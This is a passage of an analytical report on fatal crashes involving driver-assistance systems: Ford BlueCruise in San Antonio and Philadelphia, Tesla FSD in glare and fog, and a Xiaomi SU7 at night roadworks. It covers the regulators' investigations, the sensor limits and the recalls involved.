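Even this may be generous, because the Genesis could have hidden the Elantra. The recording covers only the last two seconds before the crash. The Genesis had already changed lanes by then, and NTSB could not tell when. If it changed lanes only three seconds before the crash, a sober, attentive driver at 72 mph could not have stopped in time, but might have slowed down or steered around the Elantra. NTSB says in its findings that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to begin an evasive manoeuvre. In its analysis, it says more cautiously that an attentive driver at the posted limit would probably have had enough time.

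### How much of this was the night?

Both crashes happened after dark, but darkness came together with several other things:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lamps lit all the lanes | Little direct light on the stopped cars |
| Ford's speed | About 5 mph over the limit | About 27 mph over the limit |
| Ford driver and alcohol | No sign of intoxication | An estimated 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL |
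| Distraction | Repeated looks at the screen, on record | Probably a phone, judging from one picture |

At 72 or 75 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary car in daylight either, because its cutoff depends on speed. Darkness may have affected emergency braking, which needs the camera to confirm what the radar detects. Ford lists night among the conditions that reduce its confidence, so the camera might have recognised the Elantra by day. But Ford also lists high speed and stationary vehicles, and with only two crashes, both at night, there is no daytime case for comparison.

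Darkness also makes it harder for a person to tell that a car has stopped. By day, a driver can watch the gap between the car and fixed things around it. At night the main clue is often that the car seems to grow as it gets closer. When the car ahead is stationary, its apparent size grows each second by a fraction of about

v ÷ d = 1 ÷ (seconds until impact)

A stopped car appears to grow by only about 8% a second when it is twelve seconds away, compared with 25% when it is four seconds away. The San Antonio driver could therefore have seen the Honda for nearly twelve seconds but might have needed several of them to work out that it was not moving. The witness was watching the road and still only narrowly missed the Honda. This makes the crash more understandable, but it does not really excuse a driver who looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds.

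Roads are also emptier at night, and drivers do not expect a stopped car ahead. In one laboratory study that NTSB cites, people briefly shown road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard. An empty road may also affect the automation. In daytime traffic, the cars ahead might have slowed for the obstruction, and the cruise control would have slowed behind them because it responds to vehicles it has detected moving.

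Speed made little difference in San Antonio. At the 70 mph limit, the driver would have had less than a second more to see the Honda, and the cruise control would still not have responded to it. In Philadelphia, speed was probably decisive. The Mach-E did well in emergency braking tests, but those tests went no faster than about 50 mph. The NTSB reasonably concludes that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash. This conclusion is based on test results, and the camera might still have failed to recognise the Elantra at 45 mph.

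The effects of alcohol and distraction are hard to separate in the Philadelphia crash. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have failed to react even with her eyes on the road, and might have crashed without BlueCruise. NTSB attributes her distraction partly to overreliance on the system, which it inferred from how she seemed to be using her phone and from the earlier alert. But it never interviewed her and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. The evidence of overreliance is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was apparently sober, knew the car well and looked back at the screen after two warnings.

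### The probable causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the Ford driver's failure to respond. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, probably by the navigation system, due to overreliance on BlueCruise. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, due to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise.

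The contributing factors differ more. For San Antonio, NTSB listed the Honda's position in the lane and the fact that BlueCruise and emergency braking could not detect and respond to the Honda. For Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and how Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed control. It did not list the failure to detect the Elantra and gave no reason for the difference. Perhaps the Genesis had left the sensors too little time to detect the Elantra.

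The two statements also don't mention the driver monitoring system, although NTSB faulted it in both crashes. In the Mountain View case, by contrast, the agency had named Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

The criticism of Ford's speed control is about an optional cruise control mode that reads speed limits from road signs and a stored map. Drivers can set it to hold up to 20 mph above the limit, and BlueCruise also works with it switched off. NTSB infers that it was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the highest speed the mode would have held in that 45 mph zone.

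That inference assumes that the camera had detected the 45 mph signs. The map still had the old limit of 55, and a car relying on the map could have gone up to 75. The inference remains uncertain because the Ford recorded neither the limit it had detected nor whether the function was on. In either case, BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at 72 mph through a work zone with narrowed lanes and a 45 mph limit. Work zones alone did not restrict it. It would normally have switched off for closed lanes or for lanes narrower than its minimum, but these lanes were 11 feet wide, which was enough.

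### What NTSB asked of Ford, and Ford's reply

The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles only. In the first, it asked Ford to improve driver monitoring so that the system warns about many short glances away from the road, distinguishes between a driver watching the road and one watching an object in the line of sight, and gives its alerts sooner. In the second, it asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to cap how far above the speed limit a driver can set the car's speed.

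The recommendation on monitoring fits the evidence best. Counting short glances could have detected the San Antonio driver's behaviour, although an alert in the last five seconds might have come too late. A tighter speed limit would have helped in Philadelphia. Keeping emergency braking on is sensible but would not have changed either crash, because it was already on in both cars.

NTSB did not ask Ford in either recommendation to make its cruise control respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed, or to tell owners about the cutoff. It did ask the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set the maximum speed of such systems according to what they can handle. NTSB calls BlueCruise's 113 mph maximum with hands on the wheel "clearly excessive".

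Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. It promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". The first statement is fair, since nothing in either car seems to have broken before the crash. But NTSB objected to the design, and a system can work as its maker intended and still be unable to detect a stopped car. The agency also praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for monitoring drivers' eyes as well as their hands.

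### NHTSA's investigation

Ford did not learn of the two crashes until weeks after they happened, and NHTSA learned of them from Ford. On 17 January 2025 the agency upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA25001, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years.

By then, NHTSA had recorded 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. These totals include other Ford and Lincoln models, most of which have a simpler system that steers along the lane but requires hands on the wheel. Ford said about 2.5 million of its vehicles had some form of partial automation.

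The agency describes only six of the crashes as frontal collisions with something stopped or slow in the lane. They are the two fatal crashes, two others involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involving other Fords with the simpler system. The agency does not give the time of day for the four nonfatal crashes.

The reports without a crash may reveal more about supervision. NHTSA found a pattern of owners saying that the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they had to brake hard or the car's collision avoidance system had to intervene. In at least some of these cases, a person was watching and caught the failure, which crash files cannot show. Many owners wrote that they had not expected the failure, which is unsurprising because the manual does not mention the cutoff. NHTSA does not say how many of the 2,004 reports fit this pattern, and the reports lack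 the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate.

NHTSA concluded that BlueCruise's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in night-time lighting "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several near misses. The agency planned to test vehicles and study how well drivers can respond when the system reaches its limits.

In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter sent to Ford on 18 June, NHTSA asked for the miles driven with BlueCruise on and Ford's engineering reasons for any speed cutoff. It also asked how the system's performance changes with surrounding light, the tail lights and hazard lights of the vehicle ahead, and closing speed. Ford's answer could help separate the effect of darkness from that of speed, which two crashes cannot do. In the same letter, NHTSA extended the investigation to 2025 models and asked what Ford had done to find out whether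 owners understand the system's limits.

That letter appears to be the latest public document in the case. NHTSA's 18-month target for completing an engineering analysis passed in July 2026. As of December 2026, the agency does not seem to have announced that it has closed the case or that BlueCruise will be recalled.

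## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras alone, unlike the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which combined a camera with radar. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs when low sun, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view.

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which works on city streets as well as highways and responds to traffic signals, other vehicles and pedestrians. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot, and the driver has to supervise it. Tesla first called it FSD Beta and now calls it FSD (Supervised).

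NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October in response to four crashes. In each, a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.41 million cars.

In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA had mainly examined whether the car kept its driver attentive. Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, thought the agency had been "kind of putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". He told Krisher (2024), in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, that the new investigation was about hazards the system could not detect, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

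NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot overcome. Darkness alone does not count, because headlights may deal with it, just as wipers may deal with ordinary rain. Fog at night would still count. The definition seems to overstate how well headlights work, given how late the Ford in Philadelphia detected a stopped car.

### The crash at Rimrock

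On the afternoon of 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m., close to sunset, a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the helpers, Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, who died at the scene.

Arizona police said that sun glare had contributed to the first collision too, according to CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. They did not charge the Tesla driver, because the sun had been in his eyes.

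The car news site Carscoops describes video from the Tesla that Bloomberg obtained. The low sun hides the road completely, but there are visible signs of trouble: a car slowing in the right lane, other vehicles stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waving. The Tesla veers left and then back toward the road before the impact. It is unclear from public accounts whether the driver or the software made that swerve. The driver wrote in his statement to police that "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go".

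Neither he nor the police mentioned FSD. Tesla linked it to the crash in a report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order on 27 June 2024, seven months later. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because the report used universal time, in which 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

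Because of the earlier collision, this crash is weak evidence that FSD drives worse than a person in glare. The more useful question is why FSD kept driving at high speed when its cameras could not make out the road.

### What degradation detection has to notice

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to warn the driver when conditions such as glare, fog or dust keep the cameras from seeing well enough.

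This is harder than noticing a broken camera. A low sun can overload part of the image sensor, so that the pixels there record maximum brightness whatever is in front of them, while the rest of the picture looks normal. Fog and dust weaken contrast with distance:

C = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast of an object close up, d its distance and β a measure of how thick the fog is. In fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22%. The nearby lane lines may therefore remain clear while a stopped car farther ahead fades into the background.

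Software that only detects vehicles will report none in either case, just as it would on an empty road. Degradation detection has to assess image quality separately and treat "nothing detected" as unreliable when the image is poor.

The warning also has to come early. If fog hides stopped cars until they are 60 metres away, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes very hard on a dry road can stop in time from about 49 mph, but not from 70. The warning is most useful when the car enters the fog, before there is any obstacle to detect.

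Such software typically scores each image or short stretch of video and issues an alert when the score passes a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more bad conditions but also produces more false alerts on ordinary sunny evenings. If the car also slows at each alert, false alerts can cause needless braking in traffic.

The risk from needless braking may be smaller than manufacturers fear. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That weakens the argument for accepting missed hazards to avoid false alarms, although a much more sensitive system might brake often enough to pose a greater risk.

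### Nine incidents and an upgraded investigation

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It had opened the case 17 months earlier and aimed to finish the first stage in eight months. The number of incidents had grown from four to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA learned of seven through reports under the Standing General Order and the other two from Tesla. The agency was also reviewing six more recent crashes.

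In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with the same pattern, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) leaves it unclear whether this was true of all nine incidents.

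The alleged defect also became narrower. In 2024 it was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix the later problem without improving the cameras' ability to detect a car in fog, provided that the warning gave the driver enough time to respond.

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including newer model years and cars whose owners may rarely use FSD. Tesla told investors in April 2026 that it had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers worldwide.

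Like the Autopilot crashes, these nine incidents alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

### Why a late warning fails an attentive driver

An alert about visibility reports a problem with the cameras. It doesn't tell the driver where the hazard is, or whether there is one. The driver has to notice the alert, work out what it means, search the road and then brake. If the alert comes w seconds before the car would reach a stationary object, and the driver starts braking r seconds after the alert, the speed at impact is

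u = √(v² − 2av(w − r))

where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. The formula applies when w is larger than r, and a negative number under the root means that the car stops in time. For a car at 70 mph braking very hard on a dry road (8.6 m/s²), it gives:

| Alert before impact | Impact speed if braking starts after 1.5 s | Impact speed if braking starts after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 70 mph | 70 mph |
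| 2 s | 60 mph | 70 mph |
| 3 s | 29 mph | 60 mph |
| 4 s | Stops | 29 mph |
| 5 s | Stops | Stops |

NHTSA has not published the alert times in seconds. But an alert one second before impact would help almost no one, even a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. A driver who takes one extra second to interpret an alert can crash at 29 mph instead of stopping in time.

An attentive driver can still slow down or switch FSD off on meeting the glare, without waiting for an alert, as the Rimrock driver could have done. People driving by hand can match their speed to what they can see. With FSD on, they also have to guess what the cameras can detect, and the car's behaviour is a poor guide, since it may hold a steady speed because the road is clear or because it has failed to detect the car in front. The absence of an alert also proves little, as the silent lane displays in production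 cars showed.

Supervision depends on the person seeing what the software misses. In glare or fog, the person and the cameras are likely to miss the same things, so the person is a weaker backup than in most other failures. This is a practical reason to add a sensor that does not depend on visible light.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla dropped the forward radar in May 2021, calling the camera-only approach Tesla Vision, and removed its ultrasonic sensors the following year. Tesla engineers reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but Elon Musk, the chief executive, overruled them. This account comes from *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, an article in Electrek, which is openly critical of FSD.

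According to Krisher, Musk has argued that people drive using only their eyes, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. Human driving shows that vision can be enough in ordinary conditions. The argument is much less persuasive when the sun is low, because people crash then too, and a car does not have to share their limits.

Musk's other argument is about conflicting sensors. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" now that the cameras are so good. In theory, a second sensor should not do that. If two sensors make independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average has an error σ given by

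1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

If a camera's estimate of distance is typically off by 10 metres and a radar's by 1 metre, the combined estimate is typically off by just under 1 metre. That error hardly changes if glare raises the camera's error to 40 metres.

But the formula assumes that both sensors are measuring the same object and that the software has a good estimate of each sensor's error. Ordinary automotive radar often violates the first assumption, because it can confuse an overpass with a stopped car. So Musk's objection to coarse radar was reasonable. He accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's Fred Lambert pointed him to existing ones, and reports that Musk did not answer that point.

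Most other companies developing autonomous vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Musk has called lidar a "fool's errand". Lidar could help against glare, but fog and dust scatter laser light too, so it helps less than radar in those conditions.

The kind of radar Tesla removed probably would not have saved Johna Story. The 4Runner was stationary, and the two Fords hit stationary cars despite having radar. The case for radar, which works through glare and fog, is stronger when the vehicle ahead is moving. NHTSA has not said how many of the undetected vehicles in its FSD cases were moving.

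### Tesla's updates

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash. The crash probably prompted the update, since NHTSA's summary closing the first stage of the case refers to updates that Tesla made "in response to known subject crashes". By March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

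Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* takes this as an admission that the fix would not have helped in most of them. That is a fair reading, and even in the other three the update might have helped only slightly, since an earlier alert could "affect" a crash by taking a few miles per hour off the impact. The public documents do not identify the three incidents, so it is unclear whether Rimrock was one of them.

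On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a different remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said would eliminate the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that are already at their maximum. It also would not remove fog or dust between the camera and the car ahead.

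A year later, an analyst asked whether photon-counting had needed new cameras and whether every car now had it. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said that the company had changed the cameras "some months ago" and that NHTSA's filing concerned older vehicles (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Transport Topics reported that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles, but Moravy did not say that, and he did not answer the question about retrofits. If only new cars have the new cameras, older cars still depend on software.

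Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, added that recent versions make FSD unavailable when a camera cannot see clearly, for example because of residue. Musk said that owners have to clean the inside of the windscreen. This is a sensible precaution, because a greasy film scatters sunlight and makes glare worse, but it does not help a car that drives into low sun or a bank of fog at 70 mph with its windscreen already clean.

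### NHTSA's questions about alerts, radar and advertising

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between fog or glare first coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver getting an alert and FSD disengaging. It also asks how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. With those figures, the agency could check whether FSD ever drove faster than its cameras could support.

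In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This seems like a change in the wrong direction, because a driver squinting into the sun may well miss a yellow message but would probably hear a chime. Tesla may have had a decent reason, such as too many false alerts, and NHTSA asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this had made the system miss more real hazards.

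NHTSA also wants the background to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects hazards cameras miss. The title suggests this, but the contents are not public, and the document could just as easily describe a few incidents as make a systematic comparison.

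The letter then quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than FSD has. Some are about visibility. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Replying to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Other statements concern driver attention. When a driver asked whether he could text while using one version of FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

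A driver who believes these statements has little reason to slow down when glare hides the road. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. It didn't say that any of them had seen the posts, several of which appeared well after the Rimrock crash.

The agency had raised a similar concern the year before. Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, wrote to Tesla about a feature that seemed to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. She warned that the feature could encourage overreliance and asked how it fitted with manuals that require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

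### Tesla's answers

Little of what Tesla has told NHTSA is public. Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret "in perpetuity" in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own systems and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Tesla's answer to a follow-up email has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla asked for secrecy again, for data on eight reported incidents, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

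Without knowing how many seconds before a crash an alert sounded, outsiders cannot check the claim about three of the nine incidents. Competitors could presumably learn something from the details of Tesla's software, but it is less clear what they would gain from the alert times.

The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Six days before the deadline, NHTSA extended it to 23 September for eight of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These include the answers on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting, the individual crashes and false braking. The answers about the missing chime and the public statements were still due in August.

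As of December 2026, none of these answers appears to be public, and NHTSA does not seem to have closed the case or announced a recall. Its 18-month target for the engineering analysis falls in September 2027.

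## Xiaomi SU7: a night crash at motorway roadworks in China

At 10:44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, eastern China. The car caught fire, and all three people in it died. The three were university students travelling from Hubei province to an exam the next day. The driver had been using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's Level 2 system for motorways, which steers, controls speed, changes lanes and takes exits.

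*Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the car belonged to the boyfriend of one of the women, and that she, surnamed Luo, was its main user. Luo was driving that night. Unlike the two Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia, she reacted, taking over about a second after the car warned her of an obstacle. The car was still doing about 97 km/h (60 mph) when it hit the barrier.

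### The log Xiaomi published

Xiaomi released a summary of the car's log on 1 April. 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, a report in the Qilu Evening News, reprint it, and Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident* gives it in English:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
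| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert for an obstacle ahead; NOA starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Luo takes over, with the steering wheel 22° to the left and the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering wheel 1° to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |
| 22:44:28 | The car starts an automatic emergency call |

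Both attention alerts came in the first ten minutes, and the next seven and a half minutes had none. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the hands-off alert clears only when the driver grips the wheel again, so Luo presumably did. The lack of further alerts is weak evidence that she was watching the road, because Ford's system classified both of its drivers as attentive.

Luo's reaction is better evidence. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites an NHTSA average of 2.3 seconds for drivers to respond to an urgent alert. Luo took about one second, but the log records only whole seconds, so her actual time could be anything up to almost two. She may also have seen the barrier before the alert.

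She did not brake hard. Engineers told KrASIA that hard braking usually means pressing the pedal about 60% of the way, and that turning the wheel 22 degrees at that speed could cause a skid. Photographs show the worst damage on the front passenger side, which suggests she was steering left around the barrier and did not quite clear it.

### Sixty metres or a hundred and twenty

News reports mostly say that Luo had two seconds to react, but the log is consistent with anything from two to four seconds. Whether she could have stopped depends on the exact time.

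If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it averaged 29.6 metres per second and covered about 59 metres in two seconds, or 118 metres in four. xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) puts the obstacle 64 metres away at the alert. A car at a constant 116 km/h travels that far in two seconds, so the figure was probably calculated from the log rather than measured. KrASIA's range of 60 to 130 metres looks like the same calculation for two and four seconds.

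A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes very hard on a dry, level road (8.6 m/s², as in the Ford calculations) needs

32.2 × 1.5 + 32.2² ÷ (2 × 8.6) ≈ 109 metres

to stop from 116 km/h. The braking alone takes about 60 metres. For a car that holds 116 km/h until the brakes bite, the results are:

| Hard braking starts | Impact speed, barrier 60 m away | Impact speed, barrier 120 m away |
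|---|---|---|
| At the alert | 9 km/h | Stops |
| 1 s later | 85 km/h | Stops |
| 1.5 s later | 104 km/h | Stops |
| 2.3 s later | 116 km/h | 57 km/h |

If Luo had braked hard as soon as she took over, she could have stopped within 120 metres but not within 60. Her gentle braking therefore matters a great deal if she had 120 metres.

The evidence is mixed on which gap is right. Losing 19 km/h over four seconds means an average deceleration of only 1.3 m/s², which seems low for a car with its brake pedal about a third of the way down for most of that time. That favours the shorter gap. But the car started its emergency call at 22:44:28, and if it did so immediately on impact, the gap was closer to four seconds. The car's computers presumably record times to fractions of a second, so the full data could probably settle the question.

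TechNode also cites Chinese government guidelines from September 2024, which suggested giving drivers at least 10 seconds to take back control after a warning. At 116 km/h, the car would cover 322 metres in that time.

### Why roadworks at night are hard

According to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, road crews had closed Luo's side of the motorway for repairs and were sending traffic through a gap in the median onto the opposite carriageway. She hit a concrete post at that temporary opening, according to *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), a report from the Shanghai news site 上观新闻.

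Much of what lane centering relies on is misleading in a layout like this. Unless the crew has removed the permanent lane markings, they still lead straight into the closed section. The open route bends left across the median, which is normally a barrier, and continues in lanes meant for oncoming traffic. A person can work out the route from cones, arrows and the tail lights of other cars. Software has to give these temporary cues priority over clear lane lines, and at night it may detect them late.

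The SU7 Standard edition had one radar, 11 cameras and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. An industry insider told KrASIA that systems of this type can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60. A driver alerted 60 metres from an obstacle can stop in time only from about 78 km/h, and one alerted at 100 metres only from about 110 km/h. If the insider is right, the car, doing 116 km/h toward an unlit barrier, was going too fast for a driver to stop after its sensors detected the barrier, and a warning about two seconds before impact is roughly what one would expect.

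Automatic emergency braking probably did not help in this crash. Xiaomi said that the function works between 8 and 135 km/h and does not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, rocks, animals or similar obstacles (Zhang, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*). TechNode adds guardrails to the list, again because of the risk of false braking. Xiaomi also says that the function can brake for a stationary vehicle at night from up to 120 km/h. It might therefore have braked for a parked car in the same place, but it did not brake for the concrete post, even though NOA had already identified an obstacle there.

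A map could in principle give a much earlier warning, because it is not limited by how far the cameras can see. Lin Zhigui, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, told 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek, 2025) that maps already mark roadworks but that carmakers' systems would start using this information only in future. A map that omits the closure is in one respect worse than no map, because it reinforces the software's prediction that the road goes straight on. Xiaomi's log does not show what the SU7's map contained, or the speed limit at the roadworks, which mattered so much in the Philadelphia work zone.

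Within days, some motorway operators in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang put up signs instructing drivers to switch off driver assistance before roadworks. Drivers who read and obey the signs take control before the situation is urgent.

Temporary or damaged signs can also cause the opposite error. Kang Lin, who tests these systems professionally, was driving at 90 km/h on an elevated road when his car approached a "slow" sign that had lost most of its lettering, leaving only a ring of flashing red lights. The car misidentified the sign as a red traffic light and braked hard, 上观新闻 reports. Kang had anticipated this and already had his foot over the accelerator. He prevented a possible rear-end collision because he knew which mistakes the software was likely to make, and few owners have his experience. In a survey that Zhao cites, 41% of consumers said they had never been trained in these systems.

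Luo seems to have trusted the driver-assistance system. Her mother told a Chinese news outlet that she had warned Luo not to rely on it, and that Luo had said the technology was proven. Some engineers who build such systems told KrASIA that they avoid using them at night.

### What rests on Xiaomi's account alone

The Tongling highway police said on 1 April that a task force was investigating the crash. Xiaomi had given them its data the evening before. No official findings on the cause appear to be public as of December 2026, so the times, speeds and pedal positions in the log all come from Xiaomi, which made the car.

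The log may still be accurate, since it includes details that reflect poorly on the car, such as the two-second warning, as well as some that help Xiaomi, such as the attention alerts. The more serious problem is that the company's summary omits the distance at which the sensors first detected the barrier, where Luo was looking, and how much of the slowing was due to NOA rather than to her. When people asked whether emergency braking had activated, Xiaomi described how NOA had slowed the car and what emergency braking is not designed to detect. KrASIA's experts inferred from the impact speed that emergency braking had not activated.

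Xiaomi's statement that the car was under manual control at impact is probably true, but it is little help in deciding who was responsible, because NOA had been driving until a second or two earlier and had brought the car to the barrier at 116 km/h. Legally, the driver remains responsible at Level 2. But according to *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in the Southern Metropolis Daily, Chinese rules did not settle who is at fault when a system asks for a takeover and the driver responds too late. Experts quoted in the report wanted carmakers to upload emergency-braking and takeover records in real time, with a third party holding the data. That would directly address the weakness in this case.

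Investigators' findings sometimes become public. After a Xiaomi SU7 Ultra crashed in Chengdu in October 2025, the business magazine Caixin obtained a forensic report that gave the car's speed as 203 km/h three seconds before impact, according to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026).

The families' questions about why the car burned and whether the women could have got out are also unresolved. Xiaomi blamed the fire on the violent impact and said that each door had a mechanical release, but as of 1 April it had not yet examined the car. The SU7 had earned a top rating in a Chinese insurance crash test at 64 km/h, but a car travelling at 97 km/h carries 2.3 times as much energy.

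### The September 2025 recall

On 19 September 2025, China's recall authority announced that Xiaomi was recalling 116,887 Standard edition SU7s. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025) gives their production dates as 6 February 2024 to 30 August 2025, so Xiaomi kept building cars with the defect for five months after the crash. The recall covered nearly a third of all the SU7s it had delivered, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*.

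The defect was in NOA, which in some extreme situations might not recognise a hazard, warn of it or handle it adequately. This raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* reports that the remedy was a free over-the-air software update.

The description fits the Anhui crash well, but it is not a finding about what caused it. "Extreme" is also a generous word if it includes motorway roadworks at night, which any regular driver will meet. Better software could plausibly detect barriers sooner, give an earlier warning or slow the car more firmly. It cannot add the lidar that KrASIA's insider thought would help with stationary objects, and no public tests appear to show how updated cars behave at a diversion. (A much larger recall in August 2026, of 390,435 SU7s, was about door handles.)

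### Limits on advertising and updates

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 representatives of the car industry on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash. The ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear and avoid exaggerated or false advertising, according to its public account as summarised in SMM's *MIIT* (2025).

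In minutes that circulated on social media, companies were asked to replace terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" with "combined assisted driving", according to Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector*, which relies on the trade site CnEVPost. Companies were also to stop testing unfinished software on the public, file every update with the authorities and release updates less often. Telematics Wire's *China prohibits misleading ads promising 'Smart Driving' and 'Autonomous Driving'* (2025) treats the ban on the terms as confirmed, but the ministry's own summary is less specific.

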